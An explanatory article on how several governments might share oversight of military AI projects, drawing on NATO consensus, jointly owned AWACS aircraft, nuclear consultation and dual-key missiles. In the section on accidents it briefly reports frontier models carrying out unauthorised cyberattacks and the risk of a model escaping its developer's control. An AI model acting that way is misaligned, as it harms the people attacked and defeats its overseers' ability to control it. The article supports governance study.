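# Multinational oversight of military and state-run AI projects

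## State-run AI programmes and what it means to oversee one

Governments already run some of the most capable AI systems for defence and intelligence work, and some analysts expect them to start building such systems too. Multinational oversight of a military or state-run AI project means that several governments hold formal rights over the project, such as the right to know about it or to block a particular step. No government has publicly accepted such an arrangement for its most advanced AI. Allies do share control of other sensitive work, such as nuclear planning and operating a fleet of surveillance aircraft, and most proposals for AI oversight borrow from those cases.

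"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model, including someone who stole a copy. "Compute" means the chips and computing work used to train and run models. A frontier training run needs many thousands of advanced chips (Barnett and Scher, 2025, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*). Weights and compute matter for oversight because, unlike know-how, they are kept in particular buildings, where a government can guard them or share them out.

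Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work at least as well as people. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) uses a broader definition: AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas, including many abilities with no economic use. Official US usage has become harder to interpret because President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026).

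A government might obtain advanced AI in three ways, which public debate tends to conflate. Its armed forces may buy access to a commercial model, which a company trains for all its customers, and run a copy on military networks. The state may build its own model, in which case officials decide what to train, public money pays for it and the government keeps the weights. Or the state may set up a single centralised AGI project that gathers the country's leading researchers, chips and models, leaving little or no room for anyone else at the frontier. A "national-security AI project" is any programme to build or run frontier AI, chiefly for defence or intelligence, that a government owns, directs or controls by contract. This includes purchases if the contract gives the government control over running the model.

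### What governments run in late 2026

The United States is far along in buying AI for its military. Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*, listed OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, Nvidia, SpaceX and the start-up Reflection as having agreed in May to put advanced AI on classified military networks. Newer suppliers told Reuters that the military now brings them onto secret and top-secret systems in less than three months, down from eighteen or more, according to Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*. The Pentagon's general-purpose AI platform, GenAI.mil, had reached more than 1.3 million defence personnel after five months.

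Anthropic is missing from the list because it and the Pentagon disagreed over contract terms. The company wanted safeguards against certain uses of its models in mass surveillance of US citizens and in fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on "all lawful purposes", designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and began to replace its models. An official told Vincent (2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*) that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers by September 2026. The two sides are still in court.

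Another official told Vincent that a commercial subscription at home did in twenty minutes what took four hours on government systems, where GenAI.mil offered no way to build agents. One official's complaint is weak evidence, but it fits a broader pattern in which companies develop the most advanced AI and the American military is a large and demanding customer.

Some arrangements come closer to the state building its own AI. Nvidia is providing open models, whose internals the Pentagon can inspect and change for its own purposes, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. The Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is a programme to apply AI to science through the national laboratories. In neither case is the government training the country's most capable general-purpose model.

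China's strongest models also come from companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. The Communist Party's policy of "military-civil fusion" commits the state to moving civilian technology into the armed forces, and outsiders follow the results mostly through procurement notices and research papers. Beijing has not announced a unified AGI project, but this is weak evidence that none exists, since a secret one would leave few public traces.

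The European Union funds shared supercomputers for civil AI, while defence remains the responsibility of its member states. France's armed forces ministry, for example, founded its own AI agency in 2024 and bought a classified supercomputer for it. The ministry can use this machine to run and adapt models in secret, though on a much smaller scale than the largest American companies use for training.

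### The "Manhattan Project" recommendation

The centralised AGI project is still a proposal. Its best-known official statement comes from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The top recommendation of the 32 made in November 2024 was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission advises Congress and cannot create or fund anything itself. The trade outlet MeriTalk quoted the Commission's description of AGI as AI that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", which is a higher bar than the economic definition above.

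The Commission proposed that Congress let the executive sign long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also proposed that the defence secretary give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system the US government uses to have its orders filled first. A chip maker has to fill a DX order before its commercial ones.

It is questionable how much thought went into this. *Questions unasked and unanswered*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, observed that the words "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" seem to appear nowhere else in the roughly 800-page report, and that the passage reads like an insertion. But the phrase stuck, and in February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", according to *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026), which criticises the whole analogy.

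A president who wanted such a project might not need to nationalise any companies. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the Defense Production Act, under which the executive can compel companies to accept defence contracts and can control the distribution of essential materials and services. Read literally, the law might allow the government to claim so much of the country's compute that nobody else could train frontier models. Whether the government could do this in practice, especially without the backing of Congress or the courts, is contested. The practical case for state involvement is easier to make. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that, without their government's help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing model weights.

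Experts disagree about how likely centralisation is, and recent American policy offers mixed evidence. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, reported in June that President Trump was becoming more open to partial government ownership of AI companies. By the end of September, Trump had signed a voluntary accord with six AI companies and was praising corporate "self-policing".

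### Why ordinary oversight does not reach these programmes

The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed general AI law in force, but Article 2(3), in the text from the Council of the EU, excludes AI systems in so far as anyone supplies or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of the type of entity". The exemption therefore covers private contractors as well as ministries. The same paragraph also exempts systems that nobody sells or operates in the Union but whose output is used there exclusively for defence, which matters to allies. If an American project ran its model in Virginia and sent the analysis to a headquarters in Belgium solely for defence use, the Act would apply to neither the project nor the headquarters.

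The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. A company that sells one model to the public and to an army stays under the Act for the public sale, so European regulators can still examine a model closely related to the one the army uses. If a state builds a model and keeps it to itself, there is no public version for them to examine. Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or enters service, and a secret project could remain at that stage for years.

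The European Union's *Recital 24* bases the Act's exclusion of defence and national security on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which leaves national security to each member state, and on the special position of defence policy under international law. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) rewrote paragraphs 2 and 7 of Article 2 and added a paragraph 13, but left the defence exclusion unchanged. Some lawyers think the exclusion is narrower than it looks. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* argues that other laws may still apply and that the line between national security and public security is hard to draw. That argument is strongest for police and border agencies, while a defence ministry training its own model falls well within the exclusion.

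The other main text is a treaty, the framework convention on AI and human rights of the Council of Europe (2024), a human-rights organisation separate from the EU. Article 3(4) reads, "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." Under Article 3(2), a party also "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to activities that protect its national security interests, but on the understanding that it respects international law, human rights obligations and its own democratic institutions. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) notes that the treaty's explanatory report extends this exemption to any type of entity. The understanding has some legal weight, but nobody checks it, because the duty to report in Article 24 concerns only what governments do under Article 3(1), which sets out the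 convention's ordinary coverage. Article 3(3) adds a research exemption much like the EU's.

American federal law provides even less basis for oversight. The six signatories of the September 2026 accord voluntarily committed to internal controls, an internal checking team, an outside auditor and a board committee. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Congress may try to pass binding rules in 2027. But these measures concern companies that develop AI, and an outside auditor has no obvious way to gain access when the government is the developer.

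Secrecy would keep most outsiders away even if the law did not. Classified information goes to people with a security clearance and a need to know, and foreign officials ordinarily see it only if the government that owns it agrees to release it. Even contracts with well-known companies can be hard to obtain. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that The Intercept had to sue to get. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the administration and the companies were also working out safety measures in secret, while lawmakers complained of an "ad-hoc" strategy.

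A military programme answers to a president or a minister, and the legislature acts mainly through budgets and closed committee hearings. The people who run such programmes may also help write the policy for them. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of its move to new AI suppliers, is one of four leaders of the "Super Intelligence Force", which the president set up in October 2026 to coordinate federal AI policy. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress give a board of technical experts the legal power to block a project's main decisions. That would strengthen oversight inside the lead country (the one that hosts, funds and directs most of the work), but it would not by itself give any other government a say.

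### Accidents, misuse and fear

The first worry is an accident that nobody outside the programme can see. Hastings-Woodhouse lists dangers that can arise before a company releases a model: a thief could steal the weights, the developer's staff could misuse the model, or a capable enough model might escape the developer's control before training ends. Associated Press reports that frontier models have already carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, and legislators can debate these because they are public. Only a handful of cleared officials might learn of an equivalent event on a classified network. Some of them would have reasons to keep it quiet, and allies whose own networks were exposed could be the last to hear.

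Misuse at home is a different problem, because the project works as its owners intend. In the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, at least one party outside government could refuse, and its refusal became public. The Pentagon also has a serious argument that an elected government, not a vendor, should decide how to defend the country within the law. The refusal obstructed the Pentagon only briefly, since other suppliers took over most of the work within months. A state that builds its own model would not face even that obstacle. Gibbons compares the leaders of AI companies with the American president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, and finds the same danger in both cases, that one person holds enormous responsibility. A centralised project under presidential direction would move the AI decisions from several company heads to one chain of command.

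Other countries would also have reason to worry, because a rival that learns of a secret project can't easily tell whether its purpose is better logistics or a decisive military advantage, and it may assume the worst. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compare a "US National Project", in which the government races to establish unilateral control over AI development worldwide, with a "light-touch" world much like today's. In their ratings, the national project lowers the risk of misuse by terrorists and other rogue actors from high to low, but raises the risks of war and of a lasting bad political order from medium to high. The risk of losing control of AI is high in both. These ratings are the judgement of two authors who favour an international halt, and someone more hopeful about safety research would rate the risks differently. Still, the comparison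 shows the benefit of centralising, which is that fewer people have access to dangerous models, but leaves open who would oversee those people.

### Five degrees of outside control

"Oversight" can range from a courtesy briefing to a veto. This section distinguishes five degrees of control that a partner might have. A partner is any government, other than the lead country's, that has formal rights in the project.

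- **Being informed** is a right to receive specified facts. Example: the lead country notifies partners of every training run above an agreed size.
- **Being consulted** is a right to a hearing before a decision, without power to stop it. Example: partners have thirty days to comment on the safety plan for a new model.
- **Giving consent** is a right to refuse, so that the decision cannot lawfully go ahead without the holder. Example: no one may connect the model to weapons until each partner has signed.
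- **Holding custody** is physical or cryptographic possession of something the project needs in order to act. Example: a partner keeps one of the keys that decrypt the model weights.
- **Owning a voting share** is a right to cast a set number of votes in the project's decisions, usually in proportion to investment or use. Example: a partner that pays 8% of the costs casts 8% of the votes on the annual research plan.

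Suppose the lead country wants to start a large training run, and one partner thinks the safety tests on the previous model were poor.

| The partner's right | Who can stop the run | What the lead country can still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Informed | The lead country only | Start, and face complaints |
| Consulted | The lead country only | Start after the hearing |
| Consent | The lead country or the partner | Start unlawfully |
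| Custody of the chips or their keys | The lead country or the partner | Seize or replace what the partner holds |
| Voting share | Whoever has enough votes to block | Look for allies among the other partners |

Consent and custody have similar entries in the second column but different ones in the third. If a partner refuses consent, the run breaches the agreement, but the lead country can still start the machines. If the partner has custody, the machines won't start, at least until the lead country finds a workaround. How it could do that depends on what the partner holds. Holding the old model's weights wouldn't stop a new run that begins from scratch, which doesn't need them. To stop such a run, the partner would have to hold chips, or keys that the chips need to work.

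A partner's voting share can be worth much less than a right of consent, or almost nothing, depending on the threshold that the founding agreement sets. Suppose the lead country has 60% of the votes and five partners have 8% each. Under a simple majority rule, the lead country can start the run alone, and the partners' votes can't change the outcome. Under a two-thirds rule, it needs one partner (68% together). A worried partner can then block the run only by persuading all four of the others, since four partners together hold just 32%, less than the third they would need. Under a three-quarters rule, the lead country needs two partners, and any four can block the run.

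The five degrees therefore depend on one another and do not simply increase in strength from first to last. A partner with a veto but no reliable information may never learn that there is something to veto, or may be told that one large run is three small ones.

A right to refuse the start of a run does not include a right to end it in the third week, when a test finds something alarming. For that, partners would need either a rule that the run requires their renewed consent at set checkpoints, or custody of something it needs throughout. Under the voting rule, the five partners' combined 40% is enough to block a run if starting it takes two thirds of the vote, but not enough to stop one already under way if halting it takes two thirds.

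## How NATO decides and what its members control together

NATO, a military alliance of 32 North American and European countries, has several arrangements that might be called shared control, and each gives members very different rights. Members set alliance policy by consensus. Sixteen of them pay for a jointly owned fleet of radar aircraft. Nearly all of them discuss plans for American and British nuclear weapons, but only the American president and the British prime minister can order their use. Almost everything else used in NATO operations belongs to a single government, which can withhold it. "NATO-style" oversight of AI could mean any of these arrangements, so the phrase is vague unless its supporters specify which one they mean.

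### Consensus, silence and delegation

The North Atlantic Council is NATO's main political body. Every member has a seat, the ambassadors meet at least once a week, and a decision has the same status whether ambassadors or heads of government take it. According to NATO's *North Atlantic Council (NAC)*, the Council never votes, and each country keeps "complete sovereignty and responsibility for its own decisions". None of NATO's committees vote either.

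A government can still let a decision through without supporting it. Under the "silence procedure", the chair circulates a draft with a deadline, and the draft becomes policy unless a government objects in writing. If one does, the draft normally goes back to committee. Leo Michel, who once directed NATO policy at the Pentagon, explains the procedure in a memo for Sweden's defence research agency, FOI (2024). He thinks it matters a great deal that governments can acquiesce rather than vote yes, especially when their voters dislike the policy. In the 1980s, allies also sometimes adopted decisions while one or two governments recorded their reservations in footnotes, according to the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington.

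Consensus came under severe strain in February 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq. The United States wanted NATO to start planning Turkey's defence against a possible Iraqi attack. France, Germany and Belgium objected because, as the Congressional Research Service (2003) reported, they thought that agreeing would amount to accepting that Iraq had obstructed UN weapons inspectors, and would provide a pretext for war. The three governments broke silence, which blocked the request in the Council. Belgium and Germany then agreed to move it to the Defence Planning Committee, where France had no seat and so couldn't block it. That committee approved the deployment on 19 February, nine days after Turkey's formal request.

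Turkey had made its request under Article 4 of NATO's founding treaty, which obliges members to consult whenever any of them believes that a member's territory, independence or security is threatened. NATO's *The consultation process and Article 4* counts nine uses up to September 2025. They concerned wars in neighbouring countries, terrorism and Russian incursions, and none concerned another member's weapons programme. An ally that felt threatened by an American AI project could invoke Article 4, and the Council would discuss it, but the United States would not have to change anything. NATO's definition of consultation includes simply telling allies about decisions that a government has already taken. As early as 1954, the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told the Council that in a sudden emergency it was more important to act than to talk.

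NATO's 32 member governments delegate day-to-day command, which would be impossible if they had to agree on every order. The Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR) runs NATO operations within limits that the allies approve beforehand. SACEUR has always been an American general or admiral, and also commands US forces in Europe.

The 2003 deployment to Turkey shows how the delegation works. NATO's aircraft began under peacetime rules of engagement, and the allies had decided that SACEUR would request wider rules if the situation got worse. SACEUR did so on 18 March, and the committee agreed the next day. From 20 March, NATO forces could attack any aircraft over Turkey that showed recognisably hostile intent. Partners in an AI project could copy this arrangement fairly directly by agreeing in advance which steps its director may take alone and which need a fresh decision.

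Copying consensus now and replacing it later would be harder, because changing the consensus rule would itself take consensus. Michel doubts that NATO could agree on any majority-voting formula guaranteeing that the United States would never lose a vote.

### The aircraft that NATO owns

AWACS (Airborne Warning and Control System) radar planes are among the few military assets that NATO itself owns. They are converted Boeing 707s that can spot low-flying aircraft 400 kilometres away and direct fighters towards them. NATO's *AWACS* puts the fleet at 14. The sixteen paying members, including the United States, have spent or committed about $13 billion since the programme began, including $1 billion for an upgrade to keep the planes flying until 2035. Personnel from 19 countries crew the planes from a base at Geilenkirchen in Germany, and the force's commander reports to SACEUR. Britain takes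 only a limited part in the programme and contributes its own aircraft. France has its own fleet and is an observer.

NATO owns its AWACS planes, but their crews still belong to national armed forces. Germany has tested this arrangement more than once. During the 2003 deployment, Germans made up about a third of the crews and were on board all 105 flights over Turkey. Berlin said several times that it would withdraw them if Turkey joined the war in Iraq. The government also told the Federal Constitutional Court (2003) that the aircraft could not do their job without the Germans. It had a reason to stress this, because it was arguing against an injunction that might have forced a withdrawal.

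An opposition party asked Germany's Federal Constitutional Court to make the government seek approval from parliament, the Bundestag. The court refused to grant an injunction but later ruled for the party in the main case. Its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 7 May 2008*, issued five years after the flights ended, held that the government should have obtained the Bundestag's approval because there was a concrete expectation that the crews would become involved in armed conflict.

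When Germany refused to take part in the war in Libya in 2011, it withdrew the 60 to 70 Germans serving on AWACS missions over the Mediterranean, as SAnews reported in *Germany withdraws from NATO operations* (2011). The German Federal Foreign Office (2011) acknowledged that the planes could not fly off Libya without German personnel, so other countries' crews would replace them. To free up those crews, the Bundestag voted by 407 to 113 to send up to 300 more soldiers to Afghanistan to man AWACS planes there, according to Stars and Stripes' *Germany to increase role in Afghanistan, stay out of Libya* (2011). The German Federal Foreign Office (2011) said in another statement that NATO's experts had assured Germany months earlier that the Afghan mission could manage without Germans. NATO's AWACS fleet, which Germany partly owned, went on to direct the alliance's aircraft over Libya.

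Recalling staff therefore gives a partner real control, but how much depends on how quickly the others can replace them. A partner that supplied a third of the engineers running an AI project's computing centre might halt work for weeks by recalling them, while one with three people on secondment would have little effect. AI that could do the engineers' jobs would reduce this control for every partner.

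Joint ownership also left the allies exposed to American purchasing decisions. In November 2023 NATO chose Boeing's E-7 to replace the AWACS fleet, without a competitive tender. The US Air Force then dropped the E-7 from its spending plan, and NATO's plan collapsed, according to Defense News' *NATO eyes Swedish-Canadian jet for AWACS role in shift away from Boeing* (2026). In July 2026 NATO's secretary general announced that allies would jointly buy up to ten GlobalEye aircraft from the Swedish company Saab, as Breaking Defense reported in *NATO to acquire “up to” 10 Saab GlobalEyes for E-3 replacement*. Quwa's *European Defence News* lists eleven buyers, not including the United States, and notes that nobody had yet signed a contract.

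The allies had an alternative, but partners who fell out with an American AI project might not. Techzine judged in March 2026 that France's Mistral was the only real European provider of AI models and that its models did not match the leading American ones.

### Nuclear consultation

NATO's nuclear arrangements are the closest precedent to a secret project that one country controls and others depend on. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union was developing missiles that could reach American cities, and European governments began to doubt that the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend them. They also worried that it would use the weapons on European soil without asking them. The allies spent years on schemes for shared ownership, such as the Multilateral Force, a proposed jointly crewed nuclear fleet, before giving up. NATO's *Nuclear Planning Group*, a collection from its archives,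 traces the move from shared ownership to consultation. The American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, proposed a committee of defence ministers in May 1965, and the allies created the Nuclear Planning Group in December 1966.

NATO's *Nuclear Planning Group (NPG)* describes a group that at first had seven seats. The United States, Britain, Italy and West Germany held permanent seats, while other eligible members rotated through the remaining three. The rotation ended in 1979, and all NATO members except France now belong. The group usually meets at the level of defence ministers and decides by consensus. The United States chairs the High Level Group, in which senior officials from the capitals prepare the planning group's work on policy and forces. The planning group still meets regularly. In June 2026, according to NATO (2026), ministers agreed to modernise the alliance's nuclear capabilities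 and strengthen its planning capacity.

The allies agreed on their first nuclear guidelines in Athens in May 1962. The communiqué from NATO (1962) was vague about them, but *No Annihilation Without Representation*, a history based largely on declassified documents, sets out their terms. If the Soviet Union attacked with nuclear weapons, the chance to consult would be "extremely limited". If it launched a large conventional attack, the allies "anticipated" that they would consult. If a smaller or more ambiguous attack threatened to overwhelm NATO's conventional forces, the decision to use nuclear weapons would be "subject to prior consultation" in the Council.

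These promises came with the words "time and circumstances permitting". The country with the weapons would judge whether there was time to consult, and would do so during the crisis, when it had the strongest reasons to say no. *No Annihilation Without Representation* cites a 1985 report to the US Senate, which concluded from this wording that consultation was not mandatory and that the chain of command did not require it.

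Early in 1962 NATO's secretary general, Dirk Stikker, suggested either weighted voting or leaving the decision to a small group of states. The United States accepted neither. The strategist Klaus Knorr proposed that five members decide by majority in wartime, but three countries without nuclear weapons could then have outvoted the two that owned them.

At the planning group's first meeting, ministers noted that governments could exert "a direct influence on nuclear planning", according to NATO (1967), and there is decent evidence that they did. West Germany argued in 1967 that countries hosting the weapons should have a special say, and a year later the allies agreed to give "special weight" to the most affected members. These were the countries whose territory the weapons would be used on or from, those providing the warheads, and those providing or manning the aircraft and missiles that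 would deliver them.

In 1969 the group adopted provisional political guidelines for the first use of tactical nuclear weapons. Britain and West Germany led the drafting. The guidelines treated first use more as a signal of resolve, meant to make the Soviet Union stop, than as a way to win a battle. According to walberque's *NATO's Nuclear Communiqués*, the group's early public statements also covered specific matters, including the use of nuclear demolition charges.

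No ally obtained a general veto over American nuclear weapons. When British and Canadian officials suggested that the Council might have one after the president had released the weapons, the United States objected that an enemy could then paralyse NATO by cutting its communications. American officials also said they did not have to consult the allies about a request from SACEUR until Washington had tentatively decided to grant it. In 1974 Donald Rumsfeld, then the American ambassador to NATO, said that consultation was not meant to produce a collective view. Some allies got firmer promises through bilateral deals about weapons on their territory. Britain's provided for a "joint decision" by the president and prime minister on using American weapons from British bases.

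Some allies saw reasons not to want a veto over nuclear strikes. West German officials saw that if many governments could block a strike, the Soviet Union might stop fearing one. They also expected a delayed decision to mean more destruction inside Germany. In the 1950s some in the Danish government preferred to have no say, because the public would press them to use it to oppose nuclear weapons. Partners in an AI project could also be tempted to go without a vote, since a government without one can't be blamed for the result.

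NATO now presents the group as a forum for decisions "in peacetime, crisis and conflict". That sounds stronger than its Cold War role, which according to the declassified documents was limited to peacetime planning, with wartime requests left to other bodies. According to a NATO factsheet quoted by FOI, a nuclear mission needs the group's explicit political approval as well as authorisation from the American president and British prime minister. But if the allies couldn't agree in time, the United States would still have its own nuclear options outside NATO. The allies can therefore withhold NATO's approval and their own aircraft, which would matter politically and militarily, but they can't prevent an American president from using American weapons.

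Consultation with the allies might have worked badly in a war. By 1983 the plan was for a NATO commander's request to go to all the governments and the Council. If time permitted, their views would go to the American and British governments, which would then decide. During an exercise in 1975, messages moved so slowly that American officials worried about the delay, and West Germany's ambassador complained that other countries had not sent people senior enough to make the exercise realistic. The allies would also have depended on messages from military staff to form their views, and at an exercise in 1968 a participant noticed staff officers practising how to make the military situation sound desperate enough for leaders to approve a strike.

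### Kosovo and the speed of allied decisions

NATO has never had to decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, so the best evidence of how quickly it makes decisions comes from conventional war. On 24 March 1999 it began bombing Yugoslavia to make Serbian forces stop their campaign against ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. The bombing lasted 78 days, and critics called it "war by committee".

The Council approved the operation and its broad limits by consensus, but the allies did not submit every target to it. SACEUR, General Wesley Clark, worked within those limits, and governments reviewed the sensitive targets, with Washington, London and Paris the most closely involved. FOI notes that accounts differ on the details, but that the governments directly concerned mostly settled disputes among themselves, outside the Council. A government could also refuse to let its own aircraft carry out a strike.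 As the war went on, the reviewers delegated more decisions. The Pentagon's report to Congress in 2000 described a system in which commanders approved most targets, while political leaders kept control over those in central Belgrade, in Montenegro, or where many civilians might die.

The reviews slowed the attack on Belgrade. NATO started with air defences and military targets, and did not hit ministries in the centre of the capital until April or disable much of the electricity grid until May. Allied caution was only part of the reason, as the American government had also expected a short campaign and had ruled out a ground invasion at the start. France's objections prevented some strikes altogether, and President Jacques Chirac later took credit for the bridges still standing in Belgrade.

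Allied review did not prevent the most damaging mistake, which came on 7 May when an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had picked the wrong building when trying to target a Yugoslav military agency. The United States planned its stealth-bomber missions separately from the orders it shared with allies, and the French defence ministry complained after the war that some American operations had run outside NATO's procedures. The allies could do little about strikes they did not see beforehand, though their review might not have caught this error anyway, since it lay in the American intelligence.

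Commanders disagreed about how much the consensus rule hurt the war effort. Lieutenant General Michael Short, the American who ran the air campaign, told the Senate that he would have struck hard at Belgrade from the first night and that allied objections had kept valuable targets off the list. Clark was often impatient with the allied reviews too, but he saw holding the alliance together as one measure of success. Michel sides with Clark and says few experts dispute that the consensus rule helped more than it hindered. His best evidence is Greece, where polls found 95% of the public opposed the intervention. The Greek government stayed silent in the Council, which let the war go ahead, and took no part in combat missions. If every member had been required to approve explicitly, NATO might not have acted at all. Short could still be right that heavier bombing in the first week would have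 ended the war sooner, but there is no way to test this.

For AI, how fast a review must be depends largely on what the partners want to review. A review that takes several days would be tolerable for a frontier training run, which lasts weeks or months and takes even longer to plan, but it would be far too slow for a model that is already defending a network against an attack.

### What NATO does with AI

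NATO adopted its first AI strategy in October 2021 and revised it in 2024. The strategy sets six principles of responsible use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability, the most relevant to advanced AI, means that people can detect when a system behaves in unintended ways and can disengage it or switch it off. Members made a political commitment to apply these principles to their own military AI as well as NATO's, but the strategy provides no inspectors or penalties to enforce it.

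In October 2022 defence ministers created the Data and AI Review Board to help put the principles into practice. The board consists of experts nominated by member countries. Its first large task was to write a certification standard that developers could use to check whether a system complies with the principles and with international law. The board also gives advice and lets members compare methods. It has no right to examine a member's classified model, and it can't forbid a member to build or use one.

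NATO has bought AI faster than it has developed ways to govern it. In March 2025 the NATO Communications and Information Agency, which supplies the alliance's information technology, bought the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir. The system combines intelligence and battlefield data for SACEUR's command and helps staff plan operations and identify targets. The purchase came about six months after NATO stated the requirement, which is very quick for the alliance.

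The latest arrangement is with OpenAI. In March 2026 the company was considering work on NATO's unclassified networks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested something broader, and a spokesperson corrected him. On 17 November OpenAI announced that NATO would use its Daybreak tools to review software, investigate suspicious activity and test fixes for security flaws, according to The Straits Times' *Defence alliance NATO partners with OpenAI on cybersecurity*. OpenAI said it was "fully committed" to NATO's AI principles.

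NATO's use is already substantial. Yeni Şafak reported that it had processed up to 300 billion tokens a month, including both the text given to the models and the text they produce. Tokens are small pieces of text. OpenAI also supported a NATO-affiliated exercise in which participants built AI agents for cyber operations, with an emphasis on human oversight. NATO's agency plans to study its usage to compare suppliers and control costs. A customer of that size can bargain over terms or leave, but it doesn't decide what OpenAI trains next.

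The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* recommends that NATO adopt a code of conduct for dealing with AI companies. The code would cover the risk of a small, exclusive group of suppliers and the role of civilian engineers in war zones, but it would apply only to NATO's own purchases. NATO can decide which AI its staff use and under what rules. It has no authority over a national AI project in the United States or any other member state, and the members would need a new agreement to create that authority.

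### A test case: consultation before an AI-run cyber operation

Such an agreement could start from the nuclear guidelines, and a hypothetical case shows how much they would cover. Suppose the United States has an AI system that can break into foreign computer networks with little human help, and wants to use it against a hostile state's hackers, who have been attacking European power companies. The operation would run through servers in the Netherlands, and the Dutch government asks for a right to be consulted first.

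NATO's current rules don't guarantee this. NATO has no offensive cyber force of its own. Since 2018, members have been able to volunteer their national cyber capabilities for its operations, but they keep ownership and control of them. If the United States runs an operation purely as a national one, it doesn't have to bring it to NATO.

The Athens guidelines would translate roughly as follows.

| Situation | What the Dutch could expect |
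| --- | --- |
| A destructive cyberattack is under way and the AI system is needed to stop it | Probably a message afterwards |
| A long hostile campaign is under way, and Washington plans to strike back | A hearing, if Washington thinks there is time |
| Washington suspects a threat and wants to act first | A hearing before the decision |

The Dutch would have a good claim to "special weight", because the operation would run from their territory. So would the country whose power stations are under attack, and any ally that had supplied the model or the stolen password used to gain access. Their views would count for more than those of an uninvolved member, but the American president could still overrule all of them.

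The most serious objection to consultation is speed. An AI system might find a weakness and exploit it within minutes, before a Dutch official could reach a secure telephone. But such operations usually need preparation, and the United States could consult then, even if the final step were very fast. It could also consult on general rules long before any operation, as the allies did in 1969. The Dutch might ask which targets the system may attack, whether it may spread from one network to another, and who can shut it down. They might also ask to see tests showing that it obeys those limits. Nuclear consultation had most of its influence on general rules, and these matter more when an AI system acts on standing instructions.

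Secrecy is harder to get around. In 1983 the KGB asked some of its station chiefs to watch for possible signs of a coming attack, including nuclear consultations within NATO. A state that learned of a planned cyber operation could go beyond preparing for it and block it by closing the security hole. Washington would have a legitimate reason to tell only The Hague, or to tell nobody, but it could also use that reason as an excuse to avoid an awkward conversation.

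The Dutch would also have trouble checking whether the United States had kept its promise to consult them, because a cyber operation might stay hidden for years. After a nuclear strike, by contrast, every ally would know whether it had been consulted. A promise to consult on cyber operations would also need a rule that the United States report every operation through Dutch networks within, say, a week, and give its reasons if it had decided there was no time to ask. Those reports would at least let the Dutch see whether the United States was routinely using "time permitting" as an excuse not to consult them.

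If the hearing went badly, the Netherlands might have a remedy closer to the German withdrawal of aircrews. The servers are on Dutch soil, so the government could try to have the hosting company disconnect them. That would stop the operation if there were no other route, but would only delay it if the Americans had servers ready in another country.

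## Consent and custody: dual keys, kill switches and divided model weights

Consent is only a legal power to refuse, which the lead country could ignore, whereas custody is a physical one. For example, if the Dutch government had a hosting company disconnect a server, the server would stop working whether or not any agreement entitled the Netherlands to object.

During the Cold War, the United States promised Britain a "joint decision" on the use of American nuclear weapons at British bases. The promise also covered the missiles that entered service with British crews in 1959, and Britain held a key to those as well.

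### Two keys for one missile

Between 1959 and 1963 the Royal Air Force (RAF) operated 60 American Thor missiles, each with a 1.44-megaton warhead and a range of 1,500 miles. *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) traces the missiles' dual keys to the Labour opposition's attacks on the government for knowing too little about American nuclear operations in Britain. Ministers asked Washington for a clause that "would at least appear to give the UK some physical control". The agreement of February 1958 made any launch a joint decision of the two governments, and the accompanying procedure required an officer from each.

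The US Strategic Air Command sent the launch order to the American officer at the site, and the RAF's Bomber Command sent it to the British officer. The British key started the launch sequence and the American key armed the warhead. A nuclear launch therefore required both governments' consent, and either could prevent it by telling its officer to do nothing.

The first plan for the Thor missiles was to store their warheads separately, but the need for speed soon eroded it. Getting a Thor ready would have taken 57 hours with the warheads at Lakenheath, or 24 hours with them at the main missile bases, compared with 15 minutes with the warhead already fitted. British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack, and the decision in May 1960 was to fit the warheads. Christian Herter, the US secretary of state, was advised that if the United States could claim exclusive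 custody of a warhead because it held one of the two firing keys, Britain could claim the same because it held the other.

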